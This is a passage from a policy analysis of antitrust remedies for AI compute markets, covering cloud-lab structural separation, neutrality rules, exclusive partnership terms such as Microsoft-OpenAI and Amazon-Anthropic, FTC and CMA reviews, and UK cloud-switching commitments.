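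A ban that only stopped cloud companies from controlling AI labs would be easy to avoid. In the sample bill, control starts at 25 per cent of a company's shares, profits, assets or board seats, while Amazon would have 23.8 per cent of Anthropic even after converting all its loan notes. Ramzanali therefore also bans a "beneficial interest", which he defines as access to competitively sensitive information or the ability to affect strategic decisions. This would leave truly passive investments legal. But the definition does not mention shares, and a cloud company learns a lot about any lab whose training it hosts. Read literally, the bill might stop cloud companies from serving labs at all, so a real statute would have to exempt the ordinary supply of cloud services. A ban on every stake would be easier to check, but it would cut labs off from some of their biggest investors.

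The sample bill does not stop a cloud company from designing chips. Narechania and Sitaraman would also allow chips and cloud to stay together if regulators thought the combination worked better. Google's TPU team could then stay with its cloud business, while Gemini's developers would be in a separate company and become customers for TPUs.

**Models for internal use.** A cloud provider could still develop AI solely to improve its own operations, as long as it did not offer that AI to customers. This makes sense for software that predicts equipment failures. But the exemption depends on a model's purpose regardless of its capability, so a cloud company could argue that it covers a frontier model that only writes the company's own code and designs its data centres. A limit on training compute would close that gap.

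The sample bill exempts private clouds, meaning computing that a company owns and does not rent out. Ramzanali accepts that Meta could therefore keep building data centres for its own models. He considers the exemption necessary because companies of every size run their own servers.

Google could also use the exemption to avoid separation. If it stopped renting to outsiders, it would no longer be a cloud provider and could keep all of its chips, about a quarter of the world's AI computing power, for Gemini and its other products. A complete exit is unlikely because Google would lose some $27 billion in quarterly revenue, but it could sell a cloud business with very few AI chips. Labs that now rent from Google would then have less compute to choose from than before the separation. The sample bill does not specify how to divide the data centres, which may be its most important omission.

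### A worked example

Suppose a company called Halden has a cloud, a chip-design team, an AI lab and a search engine. It owns a million AI chips, counted in H100-equivalents. Its lab uses 300,000 of them and its search engine 200,000. An independent lab called Birch rents 200,000 on a five-year contract, and other customers rent 300,000 on short contracts. Halden's lab also has a long-term contract for 100,000 chips from a neocloud.

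Halden currently decides how to use 900,000 chips. These are 800,000 of the million it owns (Birch controls the other 200,000) and the 100,000 from the neocloud. The table compares two designs. In one, Halden sells its cloud and keeps the data centres it uses itself. In the other, it spins off the lab.

| Asset | If Halden sells the cloud | If Halden spins off the lab |
|---|---|---|
| 500,000 chips rented to outsiders | New cloud company | Halden |
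| 300,000 chips used by the lab | Halden | Halden, on a long lease to the lab |
| 200,000 chips used by search | Halden | Halden |
| Birch's five-year contract | New cloud company | Halden |
| Neocloud contract for 100,000 chips | Halden | Lab |
| Chip-design team | New cloud company | Halden |
| AI models and researchers | Halden | Lab |
| Safety researchers who test the models | Halden | Lab |
| Staff who screen cloud customers for misuse | New cloud company | Halden |
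| Search engine | Halden | Halden, using models bought from others |

If Halden sells the cloud, it keeps control of 600,000 chips. It could give all of them to its lab, including the search engine's share, if it cared enough about winning an AI race. The spun-off lab would have only 400,000, all rented, and Halden could refuse to renew the lease on most of them. A forced sale of the cloud is therefore easier on the lab than a spin-off, although it sounds harsher. Both remedies leave two frontier labs, the same number as before, although a newcomer might rent some of the 300,000 chips on short contracts.

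The terms of any lease could change these results. Suppose the new cloud company received all one million chips and Halden rented back the 500,000 it was using. A ten-year lease would leave Halden in control of the same 600,000 chips as before, but if the lease lasted only one year, the cloud company could then offer the rented chips to someone else.

The safety researchers stay with the lab in both designs because they need access to its unreleased models. If Halden keeps the lab, search profits can keep funding their work. A spun-off lab would need to fund it from its own sales or its investors' money, and would face more pressure to release products quickly. But its managers could slow down without worrying about Halden's search business.

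In both cases, the staff who screen cloud customers end up in a different company from the researchers who know what the models can do. If either group notices a customer misusing a model, it will need an agreement that lets it share what it knows with the other. An order splitting the company should explicitly permit such agreements, since a strict ban on sharing staff and information could prevent them.

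Ramzanali's bill would allow the first design but not the second, because Halden's search engine would still use AI while belonging to a cloud provider.

### Non-discrimination rules

A non-discrimination rule, also called a neutrality rule, would let Halden keep all its businesses but require it to treat similar customers alike, including its own lab. Ramzanali's bill includes such a rule for clouds as well as the separation. The rule covers access, prices and quality of service, bans volume discounts and free credits, and requires providers to publish their prices. When capacity is short, providers could not give priority to businesses in which they have an interest.

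Neutrality rules alone would avoid the need to divide data centres or engineering teams. But Narechania and Sitaraman regard them as second best to separation, because they are harder to police and customers may be afraid to complain about a supplier they depend on. They also want neutrality rules to accompany a separation, since an independent cloud could still overcharge customers or turn them away. Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator's *Why and How to Regulate Cloud Computing* describes a developer who builds on AWS because of free credits and then faces a fee for moving the data out. AWS could still charge that fee if it had no models of its own.

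Scarcity makes neutrality much harder to define. If three labs each want 200,000 chips and only 300,000 are available, a cloud company could give them 100,000 each, serve whoever asked first, or hold an auction. All three methods apply the same rule to everyone, but an auction favours the richest lab, and none of them gives priority to the most careful one. Ramzanali says his rule protects customers who want "lawful and reasonable use". That wording might let a provider turn away a reckless lab, but the non-discrimination clause in his sample bill omits it.

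Similar proposals for AI labs appeared in 2026. *AI Neutrality* (Ramzanali and Rajan, 2026) proposes forbidding companies that sell access to foundation models from discriminating unreasonably among similar customers in price, speed, reliability or access to new versions. Labs could still offer different levels of service at different prices.

Ramzanali and Rajan's main example is Windsurf, a coding tool that relied heavily on Anthropic's Claude models. In May 2025 the press reported that OpenAI had agreed to buy Windsurf. Less than a month later, Anthropic gave Windsurf five days' notice that it would cut off direct access to some of those models. Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders, said it would be "odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI". The purchase later fell through. Ramzanali and Rajan believe their rule would have kept Windsurf's access open. That is less certain than they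 suggest, because a company that a rival is about to buy may not count as similar to other customers. Anthropic also said it was giving priority to customers it expected to have lasting partnerships with.

Ramzanali and Rajan want labs to remain free to refuse criminals, foreign adversaries and people who would misuse a model. But under the relevant clause of their sample text, nothing in the rule requires a lab to "protect against malicious, deceptive, fraudulent, or illegal activity". They presumably meant that nothing prevents a lab from doing so. Even a corrected clause might not cover a lab that withheld a powerful model from a law-abiding customer because it thought the customer's safety precautions were poor.

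Congress could pass a neutrality rule for models, the FTC could issue one, a court could impose one after an antitrust case, or the labs could adopt one voluntarily. Ramzanali and Rajan prefer a statute because an FTC rule would certainly face a legal challenge and lawsuits would deal with only one lab at a time. Ramzanali and Wheeler (2026) make much the same case in *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners*. They object to labs using control of a model against competing applications, but not to labs building their own applications. They also report that the European Commission decided not to extend the Digital Markets Act to generative AI.

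A neutrality rule for models is best justified as a way to protect start-ups that build on Claude or GPT. It would do very little about concentrated compute, because Amazon, Microsoft and Google would own as many chips as before. It would probably not add a competitor to the race either, since a start-up with guaranteed access to Claude still cannot train a frontier model.

### The efficiency argument

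Opponents of these remedies argue that integrated companies make better or cheaper products. Reason's *A new bipartisan bill promises innovation and choice it will deliver neither* (2026) predicts that the Grassley-Klobuchar bill could force Google either to limit the Gemini summaries in its search results or to give rival AI companies comparable space there. It adds that companies will invest less if they cannot earn money from new products on their own platforms. The article is one commentator's opinion about a conduct rule, but its argument would apply more strongly to separating cloud ownership from model development.

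A stronger version of the argument is that a company that designs its chips, data centres and models together can adjust each to suit the others. It can also avoid adding one profit margin on top of another. If a cloud company adds 30 per cent to compute that costs $100, and a lab adds 30 per cent to the resulting $130, the customer pays $169. A single company might make more profit by charging less and selling more. Vipra and Myers West, who favour separation, acknowledge that OpenAI and DeepMind both sought ties with much larger companies because they could not supply enough compute themselves.

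Supporters of separation have several replies. Narechania and Sitaraman expect cloud companies without models to work harder to improve their clouds. Leaving chip design with the cloud would preserve one of the closest engineering links, though not the link between chips and models. Ramzanali adds that shareholders might gain, since investors often value a group of unrelated businesses at less than they would be worth separately. An independent AWS could also attract customers who do not want to buy from a competitor.

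The argument about shareholders is the least convincing. Five of the six articles that Ramzanali cites for it were published before ChatGPT's release, when Amazon's cloud and retail businesses were less connected than a cloud and an AI lab are today. A higher share price after a separation would also not prove that the engineering worked as well as before. But the companies have not shown that the benefits of integration require common ownership. Anthropic trains leading models using other companies' chips and data centres, which suggests that contracts can provide much of the benefit.

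### How a separation could fail

If common ownership matters for engineering, a split would make AI development slower or more expensive without making it fairer. Evidence of this would be higher costs to train a comparable model, or longer delays in getting new chips to work, at the companies that had to split. Regulators would need to compare these companies with an integrated company that the rule exempted, such as Meta, because costs across the industry change quickly. Delays would affect only the companies that had split and might let a competitor take the lead, though some people worried about racing might welcome them.

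The parent may also leave a spin-off short of resources by loading it with debt, keeping the best engineers or giving it old chips. Which business is at risk depends on how the separation is designed. Ramzanali reports that AWS provided about 60 per cent of Amazon's operating income, so an independent AWS would have ample funds and the rest of Amazon would have much less money for AI. A spun-off lab is more vulnerable because frontier labs have been spending far more than they earn. Cancelled chip orders and departing senior staff would be early signs of trouble. The most important figure for safety is the share of the lab's compute and staff that goes to testing its models, because managers can cut it without any customer noticing.

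The hardest failure to prevent is a contract that restores the advantages the lab had under common ownership. Halden could sell its cloud and then sign a fifteen-year agreement giving its lab first choice of every new chip. The FTC found that partnerships between cloud companies and labs already shared several features of acquisitions, including revenue sharing, exclusive rights and access to confidential information. A regulator could detect the problem by recording when each customer received new chips, at what price and for how long. If Halden's lab still received new chips first after a year or two, the separation would have changed little besides who owned the cloud. A workable separation therefore also needs limits on exclusive deals.

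## Limiting exclusive deals between AI labs and cloud companies

A cloud company can restrict where an AI lab gets its computing power even if it doesn't own the lab. In 2019 Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI and became its exclusive cloud provider. That arrangement began to loosen only in January 2025. A supplier can also reserve capacity exclusively for one lab. By 2020 Microsoft had built a supercomputer that only OpenAI could use.

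Exclusive deals between AI labs and cloud companies usually combine investment, cloud services and rights over the lab's technology. A ban on exclusivity would achieve little if other clauses had the same effect, so a regulator has to examine all the terms together.

### Reading a deal clause by clause

| Clause | Effect on the lab's freedom | Effect on rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Equity | Small if the shares carry no votes | The supplier may favour a lab it partly owns |
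| Cloud credits or discounts | Compute is cheaper, but only from one supplier | Labs without a partner may pay more |
| Minimum spending | Part of the budget is committed for years | Other clouds can compete only for the rest |
| Exclusivity | The lab cannot use another cloud | Other clouds lose the customer entirely |
| Right of first refusal | The partner gets first claim on new work | Other clouds have less reason to bid |
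| Revenue share | The lab keeps less of each sale | The supplier earns money even from sales on other clouds, if the clause covers them |
| Access to models and methods | A possible competitor gets the lab's advances | Other companies cannot get the same technology |
| Board or consent rights | The partner hears about decisions early and may block some | The partner may stop the lab from working with them |

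A minimum-spending commitment can restrict competition almost as much as an exclusive deal. Suppose Birch, the imaginary lab from the worked example on separation, promises to spend $4 billion a year on Halden's cloud. If Birch's annual compute budget is $5 billion, other clouds can compete for only a fifth of it. If the budget grows to $20 billion, they can compete for four-fifths of it under the same contract.

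The FTC's *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) lists publicly available figures for such deals. Google had invested $2.55 billion in Anthropic, which had promised to spend at least $3 billion on Google's cloud. Amazon had invested $8 billion, and Anthropic had promised to spend at least $4 billion with Amazon, not counting any promise attached to the latest $4 billion of investment. FTC staff call this "circular spending" because much of the money returns to the investor as revenue.

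Some contracts also contain parity clauses, which require a lab to treat its partner at least as well as anyone else. In at least one partnership, the lab effectively could not release a new model through its own service before it was available on its partner's cloud, or offer customers a substantially better version itself. Such a clause limits competition between the lab and its partner. It could also hinder a cautious lab that wanted to try a new model on a few of its own customers first.

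Rights to a lab's technology can matter even more. Under an agreement published in October 2025, Microsoft may use OpenAI's models and products until 2032 (Microsoft, 2025). This includes the model weights, the numbers learned in training that are needed to run a model. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods last until 2030, or until a panel of experts confirms that OpenAI has built artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most work as well as people. In November 2023, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said Microsoft could carry on OpenAI's work if OpenAI disappeared. If OpenAI stopped developing a model because it seemed dangerous, Microsoft might therefore have the legal right and the computing power to continue.

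### What the FTC found and left open

For its study, the FTC ordered Microsoft, Amazon, Google's parent company Alphabet, OpenAI and Anthropic in January 2024 to provide documents about the Microsoft-OpenAI, Amazon-Anthropic and Google-Anthropic partnerships. FTC staff published their report a year later but concealed most of the names, so readers often cannot tell which company wrote a given document.

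Internal documents suggest that several cloud companies linked their investments in AI labs to their cloud contracts with them, although one had said publicly that the two were separate decisions. One company put a large cloud commitment first on its list of reasons for a partnership. One company also noted that it risked little by building servers for its partner lab, because it could resell the capacity or use it internally if the lab ran out of money.

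The partnerships also gave cloud companies information that their competitors lacked. At least one saw its partner's customer numbers and weekly revenue trends. At least one planned to train its own models on its partner's output, and one described its partnership as a "bridge" until its own models were competitive. To supply a lab with chips, a cloud company needs to know how many the lab will want next year, but not the lab's training methods.

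The most direct evidence of harm to other developers concerns chip shortages. In 2023 one cloud company wrote that it could not serve a growing number of start-ups, which needed chips for short periods and could not sign long contracts. A cloud company also complained internally that a few large customers with steep discounts were using a disproportionate share of its GPUs, and that this was "driving hoarding behavior". Ending exclusivity would not solve that problem, because a large lab can hoard chips from several suppliers.

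The FTC staff did not decide whether the partnerships were illegal or had harmed competition, because that would have required evidence from other cloud companies and labs. They could not tell whether the partners' discounts were larger than those other big customers negotiated privately, and they left open whether the labs could have obtained the same money and compute without accepting the other terms. Weber and Levesque report in *Cloud service-AI partnerships* that the five commissioners voted unanimously to publish the study, but that the two Republican commissioners found the section on possible harms too speculative. One of them, Andrew Ferguson, became the FTC's chairman a few days later.

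### Why merger reviews ended without intervention

British, German and EU authorities examined several partnerships as possible mergers. They can review a deal under merger law only if one company gains enough power over another and the deal is large enough or has strong enough local ties. Most of the partnerships failed one of these tests, so the authorities never decided whether those deals were harmful.

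| Review | Legal test that decided it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| UK, Microsoft-Mistral, May 2024 | Material influence | Microsoft had not gained it |
| UK, Microsoft-Inflection, September 2024 | Substantial lessening of competition | The CMA could review the deal, but cleared it |
| UK, Amazon-Anthropic, September 2024 | UK turnover above £70 million, or a combined 25% share of supply | Neither condition applied |
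| UK, Google-Anthropic, November 2024 | Material influence | Google had not gained it |
| UK, Microsoft-OpenAI, March 2025 | A rise from material influence to de facto control | Microsoft had not gained control |
| Germany, Microsoft-OpenAI, November 2023 | Competitively significant influence over a company with substantial business in Germany | Influence dated from 2019, when OpenAI had no such business |
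| Germany, Microsoft-Inflection, November 2024 | Substantial business in Germany | Inflection had too little |
| EU, Microsoft-OpenAI, June 2024 | Control on a lasting basis | Microsoft had not gained it |
| EU, Microsoft-Inflection, September 2024 | A valid request from member states | They withdrew their requests after a court ruling in another case |

Mistral is a French AI lab. Inflection is an American one whose staff Microsoft largely hired in 2024, while also licensing its technology.

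The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025) gives the fullest public reasoning. UK law recognises three levels of power over a company, from lowest to highest: material influence (the ability to affect its commercial policy), de facto control (the ability to decide that policy in practice), and a legally controlling interest. The CMA can review a move from one level to the next.

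Microsoft had held material influence over OpenAI since 2019, but the CMA did not investigate then, when OpenAI was selling nothing in the UK. The CMA normally has only four months to act on a completed deal, so by the time the partnership looked important, the CMA could only consider whether Microsoft's influence had increased to de facto control.

The CMA began looking into Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI after OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023 and agreed to reinstate him four days later. It concluded that Microsoft had influenced his return but had not driven it. The board had given Microsoft less than an hour's notice of the dismissal. The CMA also found that Microsoft could use OpenAI's need for compute to put pressure on it, but that the looser terms of January 2025 had made OpenAI less dependent. It decided that Microsoft had a high level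 of influence over OpenAI but did not control it, and added that this did not rule out competition concerns about the partnership.

During the CMA's investigation, OpenAI first said that Microsoft could not exercise even material influence over it. It later described Microsoft's position over five critical inputs and gave examples of how Microsoft had used that position. Regulators may face long delays if they rely on labs to complain about their main suppliers.

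The ordinary law on anticompetitive agreements suits exclusive deals better than merger law does, because a contract can shut out rival clouds without giving anyone control of the lab. American courts ask how much of the market an exclusive contract closes to competitors, and they rarely object to less than about 30 per cent. OpenAI was using about 8.5 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Its share of rented AI chips would be higher, since companies such as Google and Meta use many of their own, but one exclusive contract might still be legal even for a very large lab.

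### How Microsoft's exclusivity ended

OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft offers something close to a natural experiment, meaning a real event that resembles an experiment although nobody designed it as one. The companies removed the exclusivity in stages:

- **January 2025.** Microsoft (2025) announced that a right of first refusal would replace its exclusive right to supply new capacity. OpenAI could also build extra capacity, mainly for research and training. GeekWire reported that the change cleared the way for Stargate, a $500 billion data-centre project with Oracle and others.
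- **October 2025.** Microsoft gave up the right of first refusal, while OpenAI promised to buy another $250 billion of Azure services. Microsoft held about 27 per cent of OpenAI after its restructuring and became free to pursue AGI alone or with other partners.
- **April 2026.** OpenAI (2026) announced that Microsoft's licence was no longer exclusive and that OpenAI could sell all its products on any cloud. New products would still normally reach Azure first. OpenAI would keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue until 2030, up to a fixed total.

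Before April, Microsoft had exclusive rights over much of the API that lets other companies build OpenAI's models into their software. Slashdot's *OpenAI Models Are Now On All Three Major US Cloud Platforms* (2026) reported in October that the models were coming to Google Cloud too.

OpenAI signed several large contracts with other suppliers after January 2025. The table gives the contract sizes the companies announced, except for Oracle's price, which comes from press reports.

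| Supplier | Main dates | Size |
|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave | March to September 2025 | Up to $22.4 billion |
| Oracle | July 2025 | 4.5 gigawatts of data centres, reportedly worth $300 billion over about five years |
| Google Cloud | Mid-2025 | Not public |
| Amazon | November 2025, extended in February 2026 | $38 billion over seven years, then another $100 billion over eight |
| Cerebras, a chip designer | January 2026 | More than $10 billion |

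OpenAI's contract with Amazon came six days after Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal. But OpenAI made its agreements with CoreWeave and Oracle while Microsoft still held that right, so the right did not stop OpenAI from going to other suppliers when it needed more computing power than Microsoft would supply.

These contracts strengthened OpenAI, at least on paper. Their known value exceeds $450 billion, compared with the extra $250 billion for Azure, but the sums cover different periods and suppliers still have to build much of the capacity.

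There is little sign that Microsoft became weaker. *Microsoft (NASDAQ: MSFT) Books $24.1 Billion From OpenAI* (Prior, 2026) reports that revenue for the year to June 2026, an average of about $6 billion a quarter. *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026) puts the next quarter's figure at $10 billion, or 11 per cent of Microsoft's total revenue. Microsoft's share of the cloud market slipped in 2026, but Amazon's fell by as much, so the end of exclusivity is not an obvious explanation.

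The revenue share helps explain why Microsoft could afford to give up exclusivity. In an earlier joint statement, Microsoft and OpenAI said that the share had always included revenue from OpenAI's partnerships with other cloud providers. Microsoft could therefore lose a customer to Amazon's cloud and still earn something from the sale.

The new terms may also have encouraged Microsoft to compete with OpenAI. *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models* (Sweezy, 2026) links Microsoft's own models to the freedom it gained. *Microsoft is reportedly ditching OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models* (Wheatley, 2026) gives cost as the reason for using them. A company can build models to save money without trying to lead the field, so these reports do not prove that the change added another frontier competitor. But a remedy that makes a lab less tied to its supplier can also let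 the supplier compete with the lab.

Microsoft's deal with OpenAI is not enough to predict what a legal ban would do. Demand for AI compute was rising across the industry, and OpenAI might have obtained more compute under almost any contract. Microsoft also got something in return each time it loosened the terms, including new Azure commitments, whereas a court order might give it nothing. The CMA's investigation may have encouraged Microsoft to loosen the terms, but so may OpenAI's growing demand for compute. Few other labs could have bargained as hard as OpenAI did.

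The case also leaves out the labs that did not get the capacity. When chips are scarce, a contract between OpenAI and Oracle can leave fewer for everyone else. To judge the effect on competition, a researcher would need to know who would otherwise have rented those chips.

### Chip suppliers as investors

Suppliers other than cloud companies now have stakes in labs too. Nvidia joined a $6.6 billion funding round for OpenAI in October 2024. In September 2025 it signed a letter of intent to invest up to $100 billion more as OpenAI installed Nvidia chips, but in February 2026 the two companies settled on $30 billion as part of a larger funding round.

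Anthropic made a similar agreement in November 2025. Nvidia promised to invest up to $10 billion and Microsoft up to $5 billion, while Anthropic promised to buy $30 billion of Azure capacity running on Nvidia's chips. Chip and cloud suppliers also bought non-voting stock in 2026.

Nvidia's stakes in both labs give it less reason to favour one over the other, but may give it a reason to favour both over a new lab when chips are scarce. A rule that applied only to cloud companies would not address this conflict of interest.

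In October 2025 AMD gave OpenAI the right to buy up to 160 million AMD shares, about a tenth of the company, for almost nothing. OpenAI earns the shares in stages as it buys AMD's chips and AMD's share price rises. This is effectively a discount paid in stock, and it could increase competition by giving OpenAI a reason to buy from Nvidia's main challenger. A blanket ban on financial ties between suppliers and labs would therefore block some deals that help smaller suppliers.

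### Whether the labs needed these deals

The main defence of the partnerships is that labs could not have raised the money without them. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in 2024 that training a leading model cost close to $1 billion and would soon cost $5 billion or $10 billion. Few ordinary investors could provide that much, and cloud companies could also supply scarce chips. Documents in the FTC's study indicate that at least one company believed only a few developers could advance beyond the best existing models, and saw partnerships as an important way to get compute.

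This is a good defence of the investments but a weaker one of exclusivity. A supplier that builds a data centre for one lab needs some assurance that the lab will pay, which a minimum-spending clause can provide. The supplier does not need to stop the lab from using other clouds, especially if it could easily rent the data centre's capacity to another customer.

The defence was also stronger in 2019 than it is now. By October 2024 OpenAI could raise money from investors such as Thrive Capital and SoftBank, and the CMA thought this had reduced OpenAI's financial dependence on Microsoft. A new lab with no revenue may still have to accept restrictive terms. A rule could therefore allow short exclusive contracts for small labs while limiting those that involve the largest cloud companies or the labs with the most computing power. However, this might help a newcomer join the AI race.

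### Comparing the remedies

A ban on exclusivity needs to cover contracts that have nearly the same effect. EU competition rules are a useful starting point. They treat a buyer's promise to get more than 80 per cent of its needs from one supplier much like a promise not to buy from that supplier's competitors. They generally allow such promises for up to five years if each company has no more than 30 per cent of its market. A rule for AI compute could set a lower percentage and a shorter period, and could also restrict parity clauses and rights of first refusal.

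OpenAI's experience suggests that a ban on exclusive deals would help large labs get compute from more suppliers. It would help start-ups less unless it also limited how much of a supplier's new capacity one customer could reserve. That limit could open the market to more developers, but it might also stop a supplier from building a very large data centre for one customer.

A cap on cloud companies' stakes in AI labs is easier to check, but its effect depends on the level. A limit of 25 per cent would affect Microsoft's holding in OpenAI but not Amazon's or Google's current shares in Anthropic. A limit of 10 per cent would affect all three. Neither limit would change any cloud contract. Anthropic relies on its suppliers for capital, which is one reason to be cautious about a cap.

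Restrictions on information would keep a lab's customer data, finances and research away from the people who develop the cloud company's own models. The cloud company could still receive forecasts of the lab's chip needs. This remedy would leave the lab's funding and compute largely intact and might slow a cloud company that was learning from its partner. An order would need to let the companies share warnings about security breaches, misuse and dangerous capabilities. It would also have to address existing licences, because a ban on future disclosures would not remove model weights that Microsoft already has.

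A notification rule would require companies to report a partnership before it took effect. Weber and Levesque explain that Microsoft did not have to report its investment to the American authorities because it had not gained control, and because nonprofits such as OpenAI were exempt. Amazon and Google used convertible notes, loans that can turn into shares, which companies do not have to report until the notes convert. A better rule would count loans, non-voting shares and compute contracts together.

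Companies should have to report major changes to a partnership as well as the initial deal, with a new review period each time. If Microsoft and OpenAI had reported only their initial deal in 2019, an authority would have seen a $1 billion investment in a research company with few products, and would probably have approved it. Reporting later changes would have let authorities review the partnership again in 2021, when Microsoft invested more, and in 2023, when it invested $10 billion and the companies reaffirmed its role as OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider.

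## Making it easier to switch cloud providers in the UK and the EU

Customers whose contracts allow them to use other clouds may still find moving too expensive or difficult. Fewer than 1 per cent of customers change provider each year, according to the CMA's *Cloud services market investigation* (2025). Some of those who stay are presumably satisfied, but the CMA found that many think moving would cost more than it was worth. British and EU authorities have since pushed Amazon and Microsoft to lower those costs.

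### Why customers stay

Cloud companies generally let customers bring data in for free but charge an egress fee for each gigabyte that leaves. The fee is most burdensome for small customers and for those who store a lot of data relative to what they spend. It also discourages competitors, which may have to offer new customers a discount large enough to cover the fee. Customers who use two clouds can pay it every time data moves between the two.

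Proprietary technical features are often a bigger obstacle. When a company builds an application on Amazon's database, login system and monitoring tools, its engineers write code for Amazon's interfaces. To move the application to Azure, they have to rewrite that code, test it and learn how Microsoft's versions of those services work. The French cloud company OVHcloud told the CMA that technical barriers were "the most important obstacle" to switching (Kirkwood, 2026, *UK Regulator Probes Microsoft While Backing Voluntary Cloud Rules*).

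Software licences, mainly Microsoft's, cause a separate problem. Many businesses depend on Windows Server, the SQL Server database or Microsoft's office programs. They can run some of this software on Amazon's or Google's cloud, but Amazon and Google then have to buy it from Microsoft, their competitor. The CMA found that the wholesale price Microsoft charges them can be higher than the retail price it charges some of its own cloud customers.

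If Microsoft charges an Azure customer $80 for a licence and charges Amazon $100 for the same one, Amazon must make its servers $20 cheaper than Microsoft's to match the total price. Microsoft also keeps some products off its competitors' clouds, and customers usually cannot use licences they already own on Amazon's or Google's clouds.

### What the British inquiry found

The CMA began its inquiry in October 2023 at the request of the communications regulator Ofcom and published its final decision on 31 July 2025. The inquiry group looked at market shares, profits, prices and switching rates. It also used figures on capacity and new customers to judge whether the market was likely to change by itself.

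Amazon and Microsoft each had 30 to 40 per cent of the market for rented computing infrastructure in the UK and the European Economic Area combined, and Google had 5 to 10 per cent. The market for platforms on which customers build and run software was less concentrated, with Microsoft at 20 to 30 per cent and Amazon at 10 to 20 per cent. Both companies had earned returns well above their cost of capital for several years, and the group expected their lead to last.

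To illustrate what weak competition might cost, the group assumed that prices were 5 per cent higher than they would be in a competitive market. British customers spent £10.5 billion on cloud services in 2024, so they would have been overpaying by about £500 million a year.

The CMA applied the usual test of ability, incentive and harm to Microsoft's licences and provisionally found all three, according to Oxford Law Blogs (2025). Its final decision confirmed the harm. Customers were unable or unwilling to give up several of Microsoft's products, and some of those products were much more common on Azure than on other clouds. Customers might have other reasons to prefer Azure for Microsoft software, but the CMA thought the gap was too large for those reasons to explain fully.

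The inquiry offered AI labs much less. The CMA found that rented AI chips were not a substitute for ordinary servers and that only a few customers used them, mostly AI developers. The chips therefore had little effect on competition for other customers. The CMA noted that Amazon, Microsoft and Google were all strong suppliers of these chips and that other cloud companies were much weaker. But it was studying AI's effect on the general cloud market, and it made no finding that AI developers had too few suppliers.

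The CMA also decided that minimum-spending commitments did not harm competition in their current form, because other cloud companies could still compete against them profitably. That may be true for a retailer or a bank, but a frontier lab's commitments are far larger and few suppliers could take over its work.

### Commitments instead of orders

The inquiry group could have imposed remedies itself but instead recommended that the CMA's board investigate Amazon and Microsoft under the UK's digital-markets regime. That regime would allow the CMA to set binding requirements and adjust them later. The group called this route the only effective way to deal with all the problems it had found.

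In March 2026, the board instead postponed the cloud investigations, welcomed voluntary commitments from both companies, and announced an investigation of Microsoft's business software. The table gives the main commitments listed in the CMA's *Actions on cloud and business software* (2026).

| Subject | Microsoft | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| Period for moving data out for free | 180 days, up from 60 | 180 days, up from 90 |
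| Customer moves only one service | Free | Free |
| Data transfers between clouds used together | At cost, including on its premium network | At cost, with a free allowance on direct links |
| Direct links to competitors' data centres | Amazon by summer 2026, Google by early 2027 | Google first, Microsoft in summer 2026 |
| Requests for better compatibility | New process for competing clouds and software companies | Existing process |

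The longer period helps with complicated moves. Google had told the CMA that 60 days was long enough in its own free-switching programme, according to the CMA's *Appendix N Egress fees free switching programmes*.

Stanciuc reported in *UK watchdog says AWS and Microsoft must do more* (2026) that by October 2026 Amazon and Microsoft had dropped their fees for customers who leave and had begun linking their data centres to competitors'. Some of this work was unfinished. Amazon's *Delivering good outcomes for UK customers* (2026) described its link to Azure as a public preview, but not its links to Google and Oracle.

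The CMA now wants progress on the technical barriers to switching. In November it asked cloud developers about two of them, according to its *Business software and cloud services* (2026). One is identity and access management, the system that decides which people and programs may use which services. The other is Kubernetes, widely used software for running applications across many servers. Kubernetes is meant to work on any cloud, but each provider connects it to its own storage, networks and logins. The CMA plans another update in spring 2027 and has not ruled out a full cloud investigation.

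AI may also lower these barriers. The CMA expects coding agents to reduce the engineering work of switching, "at least to a degree". That would help customers whose main problem is old software that nobody has time to rewrite, but not those who cannot find enough chips elsewhere.

### The dispute over voluntary commitments

The CMA accepted commitments mainly because they were faster. An investigation can take nine months before the CMA imposes any requirement, while some of the new egress terms applied immediately. The board also cited the government's instruction to support economic growth, its limited resources, and the chance to extend the benefits of EU rules to British customers.

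Lawyers and smaller cloud companies were less impressed. *CMA decision to shelve cloud services SMS investigations raises questions* (2026), by the law firm Macfarlanes, points out that without a formal designation there is no statutory system for monitoring or enforcing the promises, and outsiders have no formal right to take part. If the promises failed, the CMA would have to start an investigation from scratch. Macfarlanes adds that the CMA's digital-markets unit had about 60 staff instead of the planned 200.

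The commitments are non-binding, as Slaughter and May's *CMA announces actions on business software and cloud services* (2026) notes, but some are easier to enforce than others. Amazon and Microsoft agreed to write free switching and at-cost transfers into their British customers' contracts. A customer charged for switching could therefore rely on its contract even if the CMA took no action. Promises to build better links or improve compatibility are harder to enforce because the companies decide how much is enough.

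Some people were also suspicious of the CMA itself. Its chair, Doug Gurr, used to work for Amazon, although he took no part in the decision. Kip Meek, who had led the inquiry group, left the CMA in January 2026, a year early. Computer Weekly's *Why the CMA must act now on cloud*, an opinion article, quotes his complaint of "glacially slow progress". But Meek called the March decision "a perfectly sensible and pragmatic approach", according to The Stack's *AWS Azure offer data egress sweeteners at the point of a sword*. He seems to have objected more to the delay than to voluntary commitments.

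The best test would be whether customers behave differently. Both companies promised to give the CMA figures on how many customers use the new arrangements. If the switching rate is still below 1 per cent in 2027, egress fees were probably not what kept most customers from switching, though some might still have used the threat of leaving to negotiate a lower price.

### The investigation of Microsoft's software

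The commitments did not cover licences. The CMA opened a separate investigation on 14 May 2026, partly because it had seen no material progress since July 2025 on the prices Microsoft charges competing cloud providers. On 16 October it proposed to give Microsoft strategic market status in business software. The CMA's *Proposed decision* (2026) sets a deadline of 13 February 2027 for the final decision.

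The proposal covers operating systems for personal computers and servers, office software, databases and security software. A designation would allow the CMA to impose requirements, but would not change any licence by itself. Stanciuc reports that the CMA wants to look early at licensing to competing clouds and at whether customers can freely choose AI tools other than Copilot, Microsoft's assistant.

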